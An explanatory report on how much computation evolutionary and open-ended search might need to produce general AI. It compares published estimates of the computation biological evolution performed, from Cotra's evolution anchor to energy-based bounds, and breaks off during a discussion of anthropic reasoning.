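# Compute demands of evolutionary and open-ended search as routes to general AI

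## What are evolutionary and open-ended search, and why might they lead to general AI?

Evolutionary search is a family of algorithms modelled on natural selection. Each one holds a population of candidate solutions, makes varied copies of them, scores the copies, keeps the better ones and repeats. The candidates can be anything a computer can copy and test, such as a schedule, a program or the connection strengths of a neural network. Researchers have been evolving neural networks for decades, and Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, announced what he called the first textbook of its kind on the subject. Open-ended search is a related but more ambitious method with no fixed final goal. Its designers want it to keep producing new challenges and solutions for as long as it runs.

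The case for expecting general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as humans) from such methods starts from the fact that natural selection produced the human mind from simple replicators, without a designer. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes building "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn for themselves how to produce general AI. He favors this partly because it is "the only approach that we are certain can work", since it has worked once. He adds that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation".

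### The evolutionary loop

In a simple example, an evolutionary algorithm searches for a single number. The fitness function, which scores each candidate, is 100 minus the square of the candidate's distance from 12, so 12 scores a perfect 100. The algorithm has no access to this formula and can only submit a number and get back a score. It starts with five random candidates, keeps the best two, and replaces the other three with copies of those two, each altered by a small random amount.

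| Generation | Candidate | Origin | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | random | 0 | no |
| 1 | 5 | random | 51 | no |
| 1 | 9 | random | 91 | yes |
| 1 | 16 | random | 84 | yes |
| 1 | 20 | random | 36 | no |
| 2 | 9 | survivor | 91 | no |
| 2 | 16 | survivor | 84 | no |
| 2 | 11 | copy of 9, plus 2 | 99 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | copy of 9, minus 3 | 64 | no |
| 2 | 14 | copy of 16, minus 2 | 96 | yes |

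The average score rises from 52.4 to 86.8, and the best from 91 to 99. The procedure does not calculate in advance which changes will raise the score. It makes three changes at random, and selection discards the harmful one, which turned a 9 into a 6.

Those two generations took ten scorings, or eight if the algorithm reuses the survivors' earlier scores. Each scoring here is a line of arithmetic, but in serious applications scoring usually takes more compute than any other part of the search, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. The total compute for any evolutionary search is therefore roughly the number of candidates per generation, times the number of generations, times the compute needed to score one candidate.

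Gradient descent, the method behind today's large neural networks, uses calculus to improve a single candidate for the same problem. It treats the squared distance from 12 as an error and calculates the slope of that error at the current position. At 2, the slope is −20, so the error falls as the number rises. The algorithm moves against the slope by 0.4 times its size and lands on 10. The slope there is −4, so the next step lands on 11.6, which would score 99.84. Two steps of gradient descent therefore beat ten scorings, but the method only works when the error has a slope that the computer can calculate. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it works just as well on the wiring diagram of a network or the text of a program, where there may be no slope to calculate.

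The gap matters more as the number of adjustable values grows. A network can have billions of them. Gradient descent computes how a small change to each one would affect the error, then adjusts them all at once. A random mutation changes some of them without this information, and testing it yields only a single score for the combined change.

### Outer loop and inner loop

Natural selection produced a human genome that specifies a body and a brain that can learn. Each person then spends decades learning to walk, talk and do whatever else their surroundings require. Children inherit very little of this learning through their genes, so the baby of two French speakers has to learn French from the beginning. Researchers call the slow process that shapes the learner the outer loop, and the faster learning that each learner does the inner loop. For humans, the outer loop is evolution over many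 generations, and the inner loop is learning over a lifetime.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, drew a similar distinction. He described learning after birth, which became important in mammals over the last few million years, as a new medium in which complexity could grow. Humans then added culture, which passes on what individuals have learned. In his account, culture develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than genetic change does. This limits what rerunning the outer loop could deliver, because genetic evolution produced an animal able to learn physics, but the physics itself came from thousands of years of culture.

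In a computer, the outer loop might vary the architecture of a neural network while the inner loop trains each network by gradient descent, so one system can use both selection and gradient descent. Clune cites an automatic search over architectures that had produced the best result on a heavily contested image-recognition benchmark, ahead of anything people had designed by hand.

Nesting the loops takes a lot of computing, though. If the ten candidates in the table were designs for learners, and each needed a day of training before it could be tested, two generations would take ten days of computing. Shulman and Bostrom expect something similar for general intelligence, because the fitness function would plausibly have to simulate a candidate brain's development, learning and thinking to find out how good it is. Most of the disagreement over how much computing artificial evolution needs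 is about how much of a lifetime each test must include.

### Open-ended search

The search in the table can't improve once a candidate scores 12, the maximum. Biological evolution has no such limit, because each new species changes the surroundings of the others, and one species' solution becomes another's problem. Tall stems, for example, help one plant but shade its neighbors. Open-ended search is an attempt to reproduce this continual creation of new problems. One well-known attempt is POET, a program that invents obstacle courses along with the simulated walkers that cross them.

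A second reason to drop the fixed score is that a search that keeps only what scores well on the final goal will throw away many useful intermediate discoveries. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls these "stepping stones" and describes them as a key element of open-ended search, because they lead to more valuable discoveries even though nobody could foresee their use at the time.

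Making the idea exact has proved awkward. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer the definition that this account follows. They imagine a system that turns out a sequence of artefacts (designs, programs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

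- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) is greater than that of ℓ(t, T). If the observer stops learning, something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for any T, the expected value of ℓ(t, T) falls as t grows. Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing later is any more surprising. A television that switches at random between unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

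Two examples from Hughes and colleagues show how the definition applies. AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could then learn from. Its goal of winning at Go never changed, but its opponent improved whenever it did. A system with a fixed rule for winning can therefore be open-ended, as long as the challenge keeps growing. AlphaGo's open-endedness is confined to Go, however, and they are clear that this kind of self-play will not discover new science. Their other example, AdA, is an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network. They call AdA finitely open-ended, with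 a horizon of about one month, whereas natural evolution has run for billions of years.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds that there is still no full consensus on what open-ended evolution is. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that a rigorous definition was still missing and proposes one based on whether ever better performance requires a learner to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero. The compute an open-ended search needs is also hard to estimate. With a fixed score, one can at least ask how many evaluations it takes to reach a given level, but an open-ended search has no agreed level to reach, so the compute it uses depends on when somebody decides that the results are good enough.

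### The argument that evolution has already done it

Moravec gave an early version of the existence argument. He reasoned that if a device exists in the biological world, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He also stressed that intelligence had arisen more than once. The octopus and the squid have large brains and imaging eyes that evolved separately from those of vertebrates.

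Moravec believed that weak hardware was holding AI back. He estimated that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow, and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. He was still emphasizing the importance of hardware two decades later, when *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimated that computer capacity was growing about ten million times as fast as nervous systems had during our evolution.

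Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases the argument on two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution produced it, we can produce AI before long (within centuries). Evolution works without forethought, so people, who can plan ahead, should be much faster. Chalmers considered this only a prima facie case. He noted that one could resist it by holding that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

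Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments within this reasoning. One, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. If it was non-hard for a blind process, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably do it before too long. Engineers might succeed without evolving anything, just as aircraft designers succeeded without building a flapping wing that could carry passengers. The weak step is the one from evolution to engineers, which needs some independent reason for confidence in human ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

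The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on engineers and more on computing power. It is still based on the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The added premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to reproduce, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in producing humans. Running evolutionary search on those computers should then produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

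The argument from evolutionary algorithms offers an answer to an early objection to Moravec. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objected that the ideas then current in AI might not be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. Evolution produced intelligence without any ideas, so a large enough search should be able to do the same. But this answer depends on how much computation the search needs. If that amount is out of reach, the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails, while the argument from problem difficulty still stands.

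Both versions share a premise that is less certain than it looks, because our own existence is poor evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. Even if only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produced intelligence, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and conclude that it weakens the argument either moderately or not at all, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Independent cases of intelligence, such as the octopus, support the argument only partly, since no octopus has reached the human level.

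### Units, and the scale of training today

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers do with decimal numbers. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Older papers, including Shulman and Bostrom's, use FLOPS for speed, which is easy to misread as a total. Shulman and Bostrom give the speed of the fastest supercomputer of their time, the Japanese K computer, as 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so that machine could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

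An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two figures that differ by three orders of magnitude differ by a factor of 1,000. Exponents can make very large gaps look small.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, and Anthropic wrote that many of the models "used considerably less". A commenter on that post noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. So 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable round estimate for training one frontier model, though the largest may well exceed it. The K computer would have needed about 300 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

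The best-known estimate of the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution is about 10^41 FLOP, which is 15 orders of magnitude more than a 10^26 FLOP training run. Repeating all of that computation appears infeasible, but an artificial search would not have to repeat everything nature did and might use better tools, so the compute it would need has to be estimated separately. The kind of agent the search would produce also matters, because a fitness function determines which candidates survive but not what they are trying to do.

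## How much computation did biological evolution use?

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is the product of rough estimates of a length of time, a number of animals and an amount of computation per animal. Other researchers have used different numbers and reached totals that differ from it by many orders of magnitude.

Evolution's computation is hard to estimate partly because brains do not perform floating-point operations (FLOP). A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, and fires if the signals are strong enough. An estimate in FLOP therefore describes the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the neuron, which depends on how faithful the imitation has to be. Some researchers multiply the number of neurons by the estimated computation per neuron. Others estimate how much computation the energy available to life could have powered.

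### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than organisms, because a search for intelligence would have to run each candidate's brain in order to score it. Most organisms have no brain. There are 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today, against about 10^19 insects. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Give each of the 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. That makes 10^24 neurons.
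2. Multiply by ten to cover copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest. That makes 10^25.
3. Simulate all of these neurons for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and finish within one year. The simulation must then run 10^9 times faster than life.
4. Multiply by the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time.

The estimate deliberately uses a high neuron count per insect. An ant has 250,000 neurons and a honeybee nearly a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Humans barely affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, which is less than one in ten million of all neurons.

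The last step produces nearly all of the range, because models of a neuron differ enormously in detail:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
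| Multicompartment model, which simulates parts of each neuron separately | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom publish only a speed, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, which a machine would have to sustain for a year. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's 10^41 or with the size of a training run. The total doesn't depend on the choice of one year, because a machine with ten years to finish could be ten times slower and still perform the same number of operations.

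The top of their range follows from their inputs, but the bottom does not. The least demanding models they mention are two to three orders of magnitude below 1,000 FLOP/s. That is at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice.

Their comment on hardware fits 10^34 FLOP/s better than 10^31. They write that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap between the K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and the required speed. At the rate they quote, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century brings 15 orders of magnitude. That would raise the K computer's speed almost exactly to 10^31 FLOP/s, which is a thousand times too slow for 10^34. With the low end corrected, their inputs give a total between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

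### Cotra's nematodes

The 10^41 figure comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when "transformative AI" might become affordable. The term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the six hypotheses in the report is the evolution anchor, which says that training such a system would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra multiplies three inputs:

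- Time: nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to the point where animals split from other complex life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. She also calls the period "~1 billion years", or 3 × 10^16 seconds, but this hardly matters in an estimate this rough.
- Population: between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes (small roundworms) are alive at any time. She takes 10^21.
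- Computation per animal: she gives each nematode 10^4 FLOP/s. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second.

The worms together perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. At this rate, they perform as much computation every ten seconds as a 10^26 FLOP training run.

Cotra uses the nematode to represent the "average ancestor" because she concludes that this ancestor was tiny. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, which is close to the figure for nematodes. But the human population was far smaller for nearly all of our history, whereas the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. The word "ancestor" is loose here, since the 10^21 worms are a whole phylum, not the breeding population from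 which humans descend.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, some 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. At 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, each neuron gets about 33 FLOP/s. Running 10^25 neurons at that rate for a full billion years takes 10^43 FLOP. The number of neurons and the length of time therefore account for two of the orders of magnitude between the estimates, and the choice of neuron model accounts for the rest.

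Cotra says that she has "not investigated these estimates very thoroughly" and expects that more research could easily improve them. The estimates cover the length of the evolutionary period, the computation in a nematode's nervous system, the size of the ancestral population and how artificial designs might compare with brains. Her sum leaves out other animals with as few neurons as a nematode. She also names the evolution of whatever came before true neurons, and DNA, as possible omissions that would have taken time to correct. DNA could matter because simulating the genetic machinery of an early animal with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. Instead of estimating these, she chose not to lower the anchor to account for ways engineers might improve on evolution, which she called "an easy fudge".

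### Working from energy

Computation takes energy, so the total energy available limits how much computation can have happened. We can't count the worms that lived 500 million years ago, but the energy reaching the Earth is well measured.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme, describe a calculation of this kind by Ege Erdil. It relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Erdil takes an energy budget for the Earth of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−23 joules per bit, so this energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then reduces the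 figure for four reasons:

- Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures (2 to 3 orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit (4 to 5 orders).
- Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution (2 to 3 orders).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K (2 orders).

Together, these reductions lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total would range from 10^43 FLOP with every reduction at its largest to 10^46 with every one at its smallest.

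Without the other three reductions, the Landauer method gives a far higher bound. *Bits per Joule* puts the limit at 300 K at about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would be enough energy for around 10^54 erasures. This assumes that every joule of sunlight goes into computing at the best efficiency physics allows. In the discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil agrees that the bound is very loose, but he prefers it because a loose bound is easier to justify than a tight one for a physical process that nobody understands very well.

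Ahuja and Schmidt tighten the bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the total energy by the energy used per FLOP. Their "caloric approach" calculates the energy per FLOP by dividing the energy a person eats by the computation the brain performs. A second version counts only the energy the brain uses. They argue that the result is still an upper bound, because the average joule of sunlight surely did less computing than the average joule in a human body. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 29% of the sunlight back into space, and the atmosphere absorbs another 23%.

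The caloric calculation uses round numbers. A person runs on about 100 watts, and Cotra's figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives 10^−13 joules per FLOP. A billion years at 4 × 10^24 joules a year is 4 × 10^33 joules. Dividing this total by the energy per FLOP gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt, however, report upper bounds of about 2 × 10^40 by the caloric approach and 6 × 10^40 by the brain-energy approach, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41. The difference seems to come from a unit error. Their upper bound by the Landauer method is 6 × 10^46, which, at 3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure, implies a total of just under 2 × 10^26 joules. The Earth takes in that much sunlight in roughly 40 years. A billion seconds is 32 years, so they appear to have multiplied joules per second by a billion years without converting the years to seconds.

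If so, all their results are too low by a factor of about 3 × 10^7. The caloric upper bound becomes 5 × 10^47, and the brain-energy one becomes 2 × 10^48. (The caloric bound is higher than the 4 × 10^46 above mainly because an upper bound needs more generous assumptions about the brain.) The two best guesses, 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37, rise to roughly 10^45, close to Erdil's figure. The energy method's ceiling is then more than six orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate instead of just below it.

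The slip does not affect the gap between Ahuja and Schmidt's Landauer and caloric bounds, since both use the same energy figure. The Landauer bound is nearly four million times the caloric one because a FLOP in a human body takes that many times more energy than a bit erasure at the physical limit. They also count each erasure as a whole FLOP, whereas Erdil allows 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP. The weakest input to the caloric approach is the brain's computing speed, for which Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range of 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s from Joe Carlsmith's report. The caloric bound is directly proportional to this speed.

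Starting from sunlight also overestimates the energy available, because animals can only use energy that photosynthesis has captured. Winfield adds up that energy in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. He counts 3,000 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10^18 joules) a year since plants colonised the land about 390 million years ago, and 1,500 a year for roughly three billion years before that, when photosynthesis took place in the sea. The total is 5.7 × 10^30 joules, about 700 times less than a billion years of sunlight. At 10^−13 joules per FLOP, that is enough for 6 × 10^43 FLOP.

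At that rate, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^28 joules, about 0.2% of all the energy photosynthesis has ever captured, so her estimate fits within the energy available. Shulman and Bostrom's total for very simple neurons, 3 × 10^44 FLOP, would take five times more energy than photosynthesis has ever captured. Either 10^25 neurons is too many, or an insect's neurons use much less energy than a human's.

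Winfield also calculates a lower bound by counting only the ancestors of humans. He divides the lineage into seven stages, from single-celled organisms to hominids. For each stage, he multiplies the energy an individual uses before reproducing by the number of generations and the size of the population. The population sizes are little more than guesses, from 1,000 for hominids to 100 million for single-celled organisms. He excludes every branch that split off from the human line, even the insects and plants our ancestors depended on for food.

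His published total is about 8,000 exajoules, but his inputs give a tenth of that. For the mammal stage, for example, 73,000 kilojoules × 7.5 × 10^8 generations × 10,000 individuals is about 550 exajoules, but his table lists 5,475. The corrected total of roughly 800 exajoules would be enough energy for 8 × 10^33 FLOP at the human rate.

Winfield's two bounds differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different organisms. Our ancestors evolved among predators, prey, parasites and food plants that were evolving too. Winfield thinks we cannot know how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to evolve, because the species' evolution was too interdependent to separate.

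### The cost of simulating an environment

The neuron counts leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a computer cannot simulate a neuron's behavior without knowing what stimuli reach it, so it must simulate the animal's surroundings too. Similarly, a program learning Go needs a simulated board as well as a neural network. A Go board takes almost no computation, but a world rich enough to produce intelligence might take a great deal. Sempere thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude, though he does not know how many.

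His two reference points are the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and simulations of the Earth's atmosphere, which need supercomputers such as a £1.2 billion machine that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate what such simulations would add to the evolution anchor. Running the Minecraft hardware for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Running an older atmospheric simulation machine, at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, for the same time takes 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. But neither simulation is a serious candidate for the environment evolution would need, because a single Minecraft world could not hold 10^21 worms and a weather model does not include food for them.

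A commenter on Sempere's post calculated how much computation could go to the environment without changing the estimate's order of magnitude. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, the environment could use another 4 × 10^24. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10^14 square meters, so this allows about 10^10 FLOP/s for each square meter. Every 10-by-10-meter plot would then have 10^12 FLOP/s, comparable to a good graphics card, to simulate its physics. The commenter thought this was probably enough, and added that one could use a smaller planet or less computation for empty areas.

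Sempere was not convinced, because animals and objects would cross between plots, so the computers would have to keep the boundaries consistent. A world simulated in more detail only where the creatures are might also not stay coherent.

The estimate also changes if each animal needs its own detailed environment. Dividing 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s among 10^21 nematodes gives each worm only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would take 10^32 FLOP/s, or 10^48 FLOP over the whole period, seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure. The same commenter doubted that the worms mattered so much and preferred one card per human-sized creature. The original 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would give each of ten billion such creatures about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

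Another commenter questioned the division between neurons and environment. Simple organisms solve difficult problems with non-neuronal cells, such as those in immune systems. Counting only neurons puts all of this activity into the "environment", so even a simulated landscape with good physics would leave it out.

Cotra expects running the environment to take substantially less computation than running the agent. She also notes that game-playing programs and the games they play currently need similar amounts, and that the programs could still grow. Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution did not have to compute its physically realistic world, and that simulating such a world down to its microphysics would be infeasible. They doubt that evolving intelligence requires such detail, and think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would plausibly be more efficient.

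Ahuja and Schmidt describe an extreme estimate, based on counting atoms, by a blogger called Meandering Moose. The blogger multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by 10^6 to cover other organisms and their surroundings. At one FLOP per atom per second, 10^16 seconds takes 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP is far too few, because atoms interact and the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of 10^6 arbitrary.

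An estimate between those for a Minecraft-like world and an atom-level simulation would require identifying the least detailed world in which intelligence could still evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question before giving up. They could not decide how finely to simulate the world, how large to make it or which periods of history to leave out. They also realised that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed, whereas the anchor was appealing because it relied on what evolution actually did.

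### The estimates in one unit

The table gives every estimate as a total in FLOP. The totals based on Winfield's energy figures use a conversion of 10^−13 joules per FLOP, and the rows with an environment add the environment's compute to Cotra's estimate for neurons.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Input that moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Winfield, human ancestors only (corrected) | 8 × 10^33 | Which organisms count: including all life adds nearly 10 orders of magnitude |
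| Ahuja and Schmidt, caloric upper bound as published | 2 × 10^40 | Total energy: converting years to seconds adds 7.5 orders |
| Cotra, nematodes | 10^41 | Computation per worm: Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would add 4.5 orders |
| Cotra, plus a graphics card for every 100 square meters | 1.4 × 10^41 | Detail of the environment: a card for every worm adds nearly 7 orders |
| Winfield, all photosynthesis | 6 × 10^43 | Energy per FLOP, which depends on the assumed speed of the human brain |
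| Shulman and Bostrom, 10^25 neurons (low end corrected) | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | Neuron model: 10 orders |
| Erdil, Landauer limit with reductions | 10^45 | How far living things are from the limit: he allows 4 to 5 orders |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, caloric upper bound (corrected) | 5 × 10^47 | Speed of the human brain: published estimates span nearly 10 orders |
| Cotra, plus a graphics card for every worm | 10^48 | Number of animals that need a detailed environment of their own |
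| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10^60 | Level of detail: simulating cells instead of atoms would remove many orders |

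## Does that figure limit what an artificial search would need?

Some researchers treat 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound on the computation needed for general AI, because they expect engineers to search at least as efficiently as natural selection did. That expectation is easy to defend, because evolution was very wasteful. The bigger worry is that human intelligence may have been an extraordinary accident, in which case a rerun with the same computation would probably fail.

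### The evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast

Cotra gives the figure a small role. She estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods by dividing her probability among six hypotheses, and she reserves some for the possibility that all six are too low.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | The computation of one human brain up to age 32, plus several orders of magnitude for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
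| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with trials of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Trials lasting years, but only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same large network, with trials of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same large network, with trials of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
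| Evolution anchor | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | More than any of them predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The "horizon" is how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. It is short for completing a sentence but may be years for learning a profession. For the long-horizon case, Cotra's central figures are 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and about 3 × 10^7 seconds per trial. Her median of 10^38 FLOP is therefore enough for about 3 × 10^14 trials, roughly one for each adjustable value in the network.

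The evolution anchor covers far more biology than the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI, a research institute that summarized the report, points out that the lifetime anchor includes only 32 years in the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

Cotra gives an 80% chance that a hypothesis requiring less compute than the evolution anchor is right, and a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. She could accept 25% for the second probability but does not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her forecast hardly depends on the number of nematodes, because the long-horizon hypothesis comes within three orders of magnitude of the evolution anchor without counting any animals.

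### What evolution wasted

Cotra expects a lower requirement mainly because machine learning has already matched some products of evolution with far less computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The animals in her estimate performed 10^25 FLOP per second, so they did that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If computation alone determined ability, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. The comparison slightly overstates the efficiency of machine learning, because AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games.

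She also thinks that evolution's populations were much larger than an efficient search would use. The number of worms in a habitat depends on how many it can feed, and nothing adjusts that number to save computation. Natural fitness is also a noisy signal. A drought can kill a well-adapted animal while a worse-adapted one survives in the next valley. Cutting the random error by a factor of ten through averaging takes a hundred times as many trials. An artificial test that measured the desired ability directly could work with far fewer trials.

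Shulman and Bostrom list many other inefficiencies. Natural selection rewards reproduction, and a better brain can reduce reproduction by using more energy or delaying maturity. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses that must keep changing as parasites evolve. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. It can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and change the search, or arrange a smoother series of intelligence tests.

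They add that a fitness test may not need to simulate a whole lifetime. If an hour of testing could replace a life of 20 years, for example, that would cut the search's compute by a factor of about 175,000, or five orders of magnitude. Whether an hour is enough depends on what the search is looking for. An hour might be long enough to detect an ability to learn quickly but too short to detect an ability to carry out a ten-year project.

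Shulman and Bostrom cannot put a number on the total savings, writing that "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, these savings would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The K computer could perform 10^16 FLOP in one second. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude make more sense at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, where they would leave 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little more than a frontier training run uses today. They say that a practical search might need savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that it would find enough.

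The 10^41 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an artificial search would most likely need. It could still serve as an upper bound, provided that a second run of evolution would succeed.

### Evolution may have been lucky

Our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because of an observation selection effect. Every civilization that evolves will find intelligence on its own planet, however rarely that happens. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most civilizations would live on planets without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not so hard.

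Evolution may have run on many planets and failed to produce intelligence on nearly all of them. If one planet in a million succeeds, the simplest correction to the estimate is to multiply the computation on Earth by a million, which raises it from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. If one in 10^1000 succeeds, no computer could repeat the search.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading principles:

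- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells people to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, people should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist.

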